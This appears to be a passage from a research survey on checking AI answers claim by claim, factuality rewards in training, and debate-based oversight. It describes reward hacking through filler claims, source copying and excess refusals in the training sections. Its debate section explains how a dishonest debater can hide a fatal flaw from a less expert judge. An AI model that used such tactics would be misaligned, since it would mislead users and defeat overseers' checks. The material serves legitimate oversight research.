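The last type includes a claim that the United States has the highest number of gun deaths, which raises the question of whether it also has the highest rate. Asking a similar question about the number of cyclists would show the problem with the cycle-lane reply.

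Chen and colleagues trained a model to write the questions from the claim alone. It produced 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it was also given the fact-checkers' explanation, it produced 95% of the literal questions and 50% of the implied ones. The model had 3 billion parameters and dates from 2022, so current models should do much better. But the task was hard partly because the claim lacked information the model needed, and a more capable model may still need to find that information.

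Chan and colleagues propose a similar method called "claim expansion". A language model lists the inferences that readers are likely to draw from a claim, a logical system checks each one, and the claim's score depends on the share that pass. For the shortened reply, the list might include "Each cycle trip is less risky than before." To check that inference, a verifier would look for the number of trips.

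The proposal is untested and has two weaknesses. The share depends on how many inferences the model lists, so a few safe ones could hide a false one. The proposal could also cause the false alarms that Chan and colleagues warn about in their first reply. For example, "The bank may raise rates" suggests to readers that it may not. That inference is reasonable but not provable from the claim, so an accurate claim would lose points. It would be better to ask whether the evidence makes each inference reasonable and to report the failures separately.

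Yi's results suggest that current models are much better at describing what a reader would conclude from a message than at naming the mechanism. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, read each message with a short description of its context, but not the fact-check. Between 84% and 97% of their descriptions of the reader's conclusion fully matched the reference. On naming the mechanism, the best model's macro-F1 was 52%, and models performed worst when the answer depended on missing or displaced information.

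The high agreement on interpretations is partly circular, because a language model drafted the reference answers and people then checked them. The models were poor at recognising messages that weren't misleading, with a best F1 of 39%, although the dataset has only 63 of these. A supervisor who asked a model to look for hidden implications might therefore get many false alarms.

These results favour splitting the work between a model that suggests what readers would conclude and a verifier that searches sources for facts that would change that conclusion. This search is narrower than looking for everything an answer leaves out. Checking order and cause takes less searching if the splitter turns words such as "before", "after" and "because" into claims. The splitter also has to consider sentence order, since a writer can suggest a sequence without any of these words.

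### Who decides what a reader would infer

Every repair that checks implied claims relies on someone's judgement of what readers will conclude, and readers differ. A traffic engineer who saw the shortened reply would probably ask how many people cycled, while someone else might take it as good news. Yi acknowledges that no single label can represent every reader's response. In ClaimDecomp, pairs of annotators wrote questions after reading the same claim and explanation, but an average of 18% of one annotator's questions had no equivalent in the other's set.

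The standard for calling a true claim misleading should depend on who will use the answer and for what. Some careless reader will misunderstand almost any true sentence, so a verifier that judged claims by their effect on that reader would reject nearly everything. If it judged them by their effect on an expert, it would pass the shortened reply, because an expert wouldn't rely on raw counts.

The most reliable approach is to ask actual readers, as Rogers and colleagues did when they asked the sellers what they thought the buyer was planning. For the cycle-lane reply, a tester could ask people whether a typical trip is now safer, show them the number of trips and ask again. If many change their minds, the reply misled them. But this takes time, and the tester must already know the missing fact.

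A simpler method for a supervisor judging a single answer is to write down the belief they would act on and check it as a separate claim. If they plan to recommend cycle lanes to other towns because they believe lanes make each trip safer, they need evidence for that belief, even if the reply never states it.

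## Training models on claim-level scores

Developers can use claim-level scores to train a model as well as to evaluate it, and premise (6) requires the check to keep working during training. Training often raises the score, but part of the rise can come from answers that are emptier, less relevant or copied from a source.

### From verdicts to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number, the reward, for each answer. With claim verdicts, a typical training step goes as follows:

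1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A verifier splits and checks each answer, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that group of answers.
4. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

This procedure is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs less compute. It trains the model on pairs of answers collected beforehand, teaching it to prefer the better-scoring answer in each pair.

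Flaws in a score matter more in training than in evaluation because training searches for whatever scores well. If 1% of a model's answers use a trick that earns an undeserved high score, the average in an evaluation barely changes. But if each round of training raised the odds of using the trick by 10%, about 99% of answers would use it after 100 rounds. Raising a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage is called reward hacking.

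### Precision, detail and relevance

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has three terms:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

Here S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, with J equal to 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

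Suppose an answer about the town's cycle lanes makes 12 claims, and 10 are supported. The precision term is 10/13, or 0.77. If the model adds ten true statements about bicycles in general, the term rises to 20/23, or 0.87. The paper sets the relevance bonus, μ, to 0.1, so even if only the original answer gets it, both answers score about 0.87.

Adding a claim raises the expected value of the precision term whenever the claim's chance of passing is higher than the term's current value. A truism about bicycles passes almost every time. A conclusion about whether the bike lanes made cycling safer might have a 40% chance, so including it would lower the expected score. The precision term therefore rewards a model for adding facts nobody asked for and leaving out the judgement the person wanted.

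The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the three terms. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
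| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had inflated its score with correct general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, but then included a statement that details of his work were not readily available and a list of facts about immigration law.

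Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept a precision gain of 23.1 points. This is the paper's main model, and it doesn't use the detail term. Training on pairs with DPO gave nearly the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%.

These results have two weaknesses. The relevance term rewards the model when a judge prefers its output to that of its original version, and the win rate measures almost the same thing with a different judge. VeriScore's procedure also produced both the training reward and the final precision figures, though with different models inside it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human validation and that training could have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks.

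### Rewarding coverage with a checklist

A detail term counts supported claims without asking whether the answer needed them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use a checklist instead. Before training, the original model writes eight answers to each question. A verifier checks their claims against Wikipedia, and the important supported ones become the checklist. The method, KLCF, then combines three scores:

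- **Recall** is the share of checklist facts that the new answer states correctly.
- **Precision** is the share stated correctly among the checklist facts that the answer either states or contradicts.
- **Truthfulness** is the average score that a small model gives to all the claims in the answer. Li and colleagues trained it on claims that Wikipedia had supported or refuted, so the reward needs no searches during training.

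Suppose the checklist has ten facts, and an answer gets six right, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 6/7, or about 86%. A true statement about bicycles in general would raise these scores only if it was on the checklist, though it could still raise the truthfulness score.

Li and colleagues varied the weights on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the next table, recall and precision come from a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia, and recall is based on a target of 32 supported claims, not on the checklist. The win rate comes from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers.

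| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

When trained on the truthfulness score alone, the model made fewer mistakes mostly by saying less. The combined reward improved precision without making the model say less. The win rates near 95% are less impressive than they look because the model was compared with a raw pretrained model given only ten example answers.

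The checklist is also limited to what the original model already knows. For the cycle-lane question, it could include the fall in trips only if one of the eight answers had mentioned it. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express its existing knowledge honestly rather than learn new facts.

### A reproduction of five methods

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and did not fully reproduce any of them. They use the name FactGRPO for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. KLCF was not among the five.

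| Method | What it rewards | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | A higher share of supported claims, using DPO | The gain in precision returned. The win rate against ordinary training was 37.7%, compared with a published 51.2%. |
| FactAlign | Answers and single sentences that score well for factuality | The released model gained 2.7 points on F1@100. A smaller retrained model lost 2.6. |
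| KnowRL | A right answer (+2), a refusal (+1) or a wrong answer (−1), plus format and supported facts | The released model's accuracy rose, but it refused 93% of questions. |
| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two benchmarks, compared with published gains of about 20. |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model seems not to know | Gains returned on two of four datasets, and the model never refused. |

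KnowRL shows how a score can rise while performance falls. The released model's accuracy on 500 short questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy counted only attempted questions, and the trained model attempted about 35. The correctness reward also encourages refusals. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is lower than the reward of 1 for refusing whenever p is below two-thirds.

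Amatya and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and compared the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of requests for long answers. No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. After the researchers filtered irrelevant claims out of the long answers, there were two small exceptions, both on biographies. FAITH improved precision, but its answers were about one word long. FactGRPO raised the F1 score by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the target number of claims went from 20 to 23.

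Filler claims were also common in the reproduction. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model generated a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. That model was trained without the relevance term, but a second model trained with it behaved much the same. The judge preferred the second model's answers to the original's about a third of the time, so relevance contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

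Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. Training isn't the only cause, because the untrained model also lost 6.8 points on biographies and 12.7 on general requests. FactGRPO lost the least on biographies (4.1) and the most on general requests (15.3). The true losses are probably smaller, because two annotators audited 300 claims and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals.

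The reproduction is weak evidence against FactGRPO in particular. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original work, trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and trained each method only once. Their results also depended on the evidence they used. When they checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to significantly above it. The published gain of 23.1 points lacks independent confirmation, but this study doesn't refute it.

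### Copying from the sources

A model that answers from retrieved documents can also score well easily by copying them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied a common reward for such models, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. This reward scores whole sentences, but scoring atomic claims would create a similar incentive to copy.

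If the passages support a share s_c of copied sentences and a share s_a of those the model writes itself, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In a made-up example where 98% of copied sentences and 92% of the model's own are supported, going from 40% copied to 70% raises the reward from 94.4% to 96.2% without making the model's own sentences more reliable. In a real test on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the sentences that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

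Pham and colleagues trained this model on the reward, first alone and then with two common defences. One is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The other subtracts points for copied text. The last column shows how often the model's answers contained the expected short answers.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers |
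|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward rose in every case, but the answers became less useful. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused to answer most questions. About two-thirds of its sentences were also vacuous, meaning the checker would accept them given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

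Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), rewards a sentence only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words come from copied runs of five or more words.
- The checker doesn't already accept it on the basis of the question alone.
- The retrieved passages support it.

ASC also compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it can reinforce a copied sentence because the rest of the answer scored well.

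Across four models and five datasets, ASC cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. The models also wrote a median of 46% more supported sentences of their own. Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences on 250 questions, with the share falling from 33.2% to 24.8%. Two language-model judges rated the full answers about as good as the original models' answers.

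The copy test compares exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Copying is poor evidence that a model can draw correct statements from its sources, though it is sometimes what the reader wants, as when quoting a legal rule. The trained models also refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

### Rewards on reasoning steps

A reward can also apply to the reasoning before the final answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, observed that models trained heavily on reasoning made more factual errors than comparable models without that training. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 told correct answers from false ones in 51.8% of cases, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3. They examined 200 questions that only DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and found that most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

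The FSPO method gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the supplied evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. If four sentences get +1, +1, 0 and −1 and the answer is right, the reward is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

FSPO also adjusts training for individual sentences, making contradicted ones less likely even in answers that score above the group average, and supported ones more likely even in answers that score below it. This should help when a correct answer contains a faulty step, because training on outcomes alone would reinforce that step.

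Li and Ng used FSPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that came with Wikipedia passages. Its score on the benchmark above rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Much of the mathematics gain could come from ordinary training on right answers. A fairer comparison is with GRPO, trained on the same questions without the factuality scores. FSPO beat GRPO on both factual questions and competition mathematics.

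However, FSPO compares each sentence with the evidence, not with the earlier steps. If the evidence contained the town's injury counts, "The lanes have made cycling safer" would probably get 0, the same as "Wait, let me think". Training would then make the claim more likely whenever the whole answer scored above average. A sentence copied from the evidence would get +1, so the incentive Pham and colleagues describe applies here too. FSPO also needs questions with known answers, which open-ended tasks lack.

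In subjects with exact rules, a program could replace the language model that scores each step. If a model explains a chess move, for instance, a chess engine could check whether the move is legal and whether it loses a piece. As with other tools, a claim could be mistranslated when it is put into a form the engine can test. The model could also fill its explanation with correct remarks about pieces that don't matter.

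Training could similarly use a logic solver to reward each valid deduction that the reasoning hasn't already stated. But it is hard to define what counts as new. A model can validly deduce "The town met its target or the mayor owns a boat" from "The town met its target", and it could keep producing valid sentences like this forever without repeating one. A useful reward would have to measure progress towards answering the question, for example by counting how many possible answers a step rules out. Counting works for puzzles with a fixed list of answers, but not for deciding whether a town should build more lanes.

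### What the defences leave open

Each defence makes some tricks less profitable but leaves others:

| Defence | What it discourages | What can still earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance judge | Answers worse than the original model's | Filler that adds more to precision than the judge takes away |
| Checklist of facts | Leaving out what the original model knows | Omissions that the original model would make too |
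| Authored-Sentence Credit | Copying, and restating the question | Close paraphrases, and supported sentences that miss the point |
| Scores for reasoning steps | Contradicted steps in a correct answer | Unsupported inferences, and sentences copied from the evidence |

Combining defences should help because they miss different problems. Core's selection step, which excludes trivial and repeated claims, could also remove some of the emptier filler. But a combined reward needs weights, and small changes to them can affect the results. In the ablations of *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, raising the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the win rate from 51.8% to 45.7%.

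For premise (6), it matters whether training exploits wrong verdicts or the way the score combines correct ones. In these studies, it mostly seems to exploit the way verdicts are combined. The facts about immigration law are supported, and so are most sentences copied from a source. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, annotators confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted and on which they agreed with each other. Most of those claims came from trained models. A more accurate verifier would therefore do little to stop this kind of reward hacking.

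So premise (6) is better supported for verdicts on single claims than for scores on whole answers. Even for single claims, the evidence comes only from fairly small models and short training runs. A stronger writer, trained for longer, might also learn to write false claims that the verifier accepts.

A developer can limit the damage by keeping some measures out of the reward, as Pham and colleagues did with their separate judge and human annotators. If the reward rises while those measures stay flat or fall, the model is probably exploiting the score. This check works only if the developer doesn't also train on those measures or repeatedly pick the model version that scores best on them.

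## Can a less expert judge rely on the parts?

Premise (6) also requires the check to work when the writer knows more than the judge. Splitting might help, because someone who couldn't judge a medical review as a whole might still be able to judge each small piece. The main objection is that a false argument can consist almost entirely of pieces that pass.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can answer a hard question by splitting it into small subquestions, answering each one separately and combining the answers. To find out whether a town's cycle lanes have made cycling safer, one person might look up the number of injuries, another the number of trips, and another the figures for similar towns. The work can be shared, but whoever splits the question has to know enough to ask about the number of trips.

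The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how this could be used to train models. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then solves larger problems with that model's help, and a second model learns to imitate the pair. Repeating this should produce one model that can do the work of a large team. Debate is a related method in which two models propose competing answers and criticise each other's, so nobody has to work through every subtask.

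Both methods rely on the factored cognition hypothesis, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020). Under this hypothesis, much of what a model knows may be supported by an argument that a person can understand step by step, even if the argument is extremely long. The argument doesn't have to match how the model reached its answer.

### Ought's two studies

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), from Ought, applied this idea to questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple split, runs it on papers with known answers, and checks the intermediate outputs to see which part failed. The developer then improves that part, often by splitting it further, and repeats the process.

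| Task | Accuracy of the starting system | Accuracy of the final split |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clinical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

On the first task, the researchers combined two approaches. The first copied their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial and asking whether any received a placebo. The second asked about every paragraph and combined the answers, and it produced almost all of the gain. A simple keyword search also scored 94%. The split therefore helped mainly by getting the model to use the whole paper. The study didn't test a less expert judge, because the developer always had the correct answers.

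Correct parts don't guarantee a correct whole either. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, which found that when a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Newer models probably do better.

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, extended the idea at Elicit, the research assistant that Ought had developed. Their system splits a summary into claims, estimates the probability that the source supports each one, and multiplies the probabilities. On a benchmark of summaries, half of which contained a subtle error, ChatGPT was 71.2% accurate with this method and 61.2% accurate when it reasoned about the whole summary. Listing and checking every claim in a single prompt gave 63.3%, so checking the claims separately seems to have helped. The method raised GPT-4's accuracy by less than one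 percentage point.

When the researchers asked contractors without expertise to evaluate academic claims, agreement on unsupported claims was only 38%. The researchers also inspected about 100 claims themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on every claim it accepted and on 66% of those it rejected. They thought they would probably have missed many of the subtler errors, such as a slightly exaggerated finding, without GPT-4's critiques. This suggests that critiques help people find errors. It also makes the perfect agreement on accepted claims less reassuring, because no critique would have pointed the researchers to an error that GPT-4 had missed.

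### The obfuscated arguments problem

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. Each debater supported an answer with subclaims, smaller claims that may need splitting themselves. The debate then moved to one of these and continued until it reached something the judge could decide. They fixed several problems with this format, for example by letting debaters challenge the overall impression that a set of true claims gave instead of attacking one of the claims.

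One problem remained. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find. This happens under five conditions:

1. The argument depends on so many steps that a few false ones, or even one, can ruin it.
2. It is too long to check in full, and checking a few random steps would probably miss the flaw.
3. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows which step is.
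4. Some correct arguments are just as long and fragile, and a dishonest critic can say that they contain a flaw somewhere too.
5. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the critic would have found a flaw in the correct argument if it had one.

The judge then sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater trusts a long argument, and the other says it probably has a flaw but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

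RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, provides a simple example. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. Of these claims, 999 are true. To say which one is false, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the factor is, and repeating this for smaller and smaller ranges would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They found the flawed physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

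They also give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In classical logic, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. That leaves two possibilities:

- If A is true, the claim "A" is true and the claim "if A, then F" is false.
- If A is false, the claim "A" is false and the claim "if A, then F" is true.

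Exactly one claim is false either way, and the debater can split each claim again by the same method. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

Honest arguments in the physics debates were also hard to judge. Less than half of one argument contained about 30 subclaims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a subclaim to side with the honest debater. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. The researchers also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

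### Why this is not just one bad step

The 25% figure in the cycle-lane reply is an ordinary bad step. The reply is short, and anyone who checks the calculation will find the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, however, the main subclaims are too complex to check directly, so the judge has to split them further, and nobody can tell which subclaim contains the flaw.

Checking every step at the lowest level would still find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that a complicated debate is unnecessary if the debaters can write out the whole argument and a model can check it. The problem therefore affects a judge who hopes to trust a huge argument after looking at a small part of it, but not a full check of a short reply.

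Expert knowledge makes the problem worse. An expert can be rightly confident in an answer from having seen many similar cases. Explaining that confidence in steps a layperson can check may require a very long argument, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in that argument. For example, a traffic engineer might correctly distrust a town's injury figures without being able to prove to a judge that they are wrong.

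### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
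2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new pieces. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite.
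5. The debate continues on one of the new pieces. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its expected gain is

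0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can gain from hiding the flaw only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is. In the older format, the honest critic had to pick out the false subclaim.

### Why the argument must be stable

The estimator can use the same doubts against a correct argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator could still claim that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. It would then be completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so the prover would gain little by challenging any of them.

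The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | Supporting subclaims that must fail to overturn it | ρ |
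|---|---|---|
| Ten subclaims, all of them necessary | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| A majority of 99 studies supports the claim, and 66 do | 17 of 66 | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies supports the claim, but only 50 do | 1 of 50 | 50 |

If an argument is too unstable, the protocol favours the estimator even when the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. They also suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step, and debate the rest.

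The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't require stability, but it has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right result on any particular one. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

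### A simpler protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler procedure. The prover splits the question into subclaims and says whether each is true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the prover loses. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. They repeat this for a set number of levels, d, and a human judges the last subclaim.

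If the prover's original answer is wrong, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another wrong answer, so one debate with d levels catches the prover with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching the prover. Each debate needs at most one human judgement. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgements.

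Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one applies to each question individually. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The critic needs to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can reduce the number of human judgements much further if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but not information about how they reach them.

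These results rest on three assumptions:

- An honest prover can find a split with low sensitivity and answer every subclaim in it.
- Correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct answer to the question.
- The human judge is right about the last subclaim.

The assumption that correct answers lead to a correct conclusion is a lot like premises (4) and (5). Suppose the prover splits "The lanes have made cycling safer" into "The lanes opened in January 2023" and "Injuries fell in 2023". Both are true, so the prover would win however many times the debate ran. The protocol rules out such a split by requiring everyone to agree in advance on valid ways to combine subclaims. In practice, someone would have to notice that these two subclaims don't establish the conclusion.

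Both papers prove theorems from assumptions, and neither tests its protocol on people or language models. The theorems can't show that a non-expert would recognise a bad split or that important real arguments are stable. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate helped some weaker language models judge answers, but those experiments used different protocols.

### The human cost of checking

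Someone who can judge every claim still has to find the evidence for it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main work in checking a research agent's report is tracing the evidence rather than reading the text. A reader has to work out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the sources disagree.

One proposal is that developers design and evaluate research agents for claim-level auditability. Every key claim should link to specific evidence and include a record of how that evidence supports or contradicts it. A log of the agent's searches isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why a page supports a claim. Provenance is the trail from a claim back to its evidence, and the proposed standard has four measures: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. Measuring audit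 effort is useful because a system could provide a complete trail that takes a reader days to follow.

In one example, an AI system tried to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used more resources. The resulting paper still claimed better efficiency, based mainly on accuracy. A reader could confirm the accuracy figures and miss the problem. Linking the claim to the original goal and the figures for resource use would make the problem easier to see.

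There is little direct evidence on whether such links, or verdicts on individual claims, help readers judge an answer correctly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xie and colleagues in which asking a model subquestions helped people tell when its answers were right. The experts in *DeepFact* corrected some of their mistakes after seeing an AI agent's verdict. Neither result shows that a non-expert with a list of verdicts could judge the conclusion of a research report.

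How much a person needs to check also depends on the argument. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and each takes three minutes to check, so a full check takes ten hours. If a verifier flags 20 claims, the reader can check those in an hour but has to trust the verifier on the other 180. The reader could check a random 30 of those 180 in another 90 minutes. If all 30 are right, the reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the 180 are wrong.

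That may be enough for a conclusion based on a large majority of many studies. But if the conclusion needs all 180 claims to be true and only one is false, the random check has a five in six chance of missing it. A reader should therefore find out which claims the conclusion depends on before deciding how many to check.
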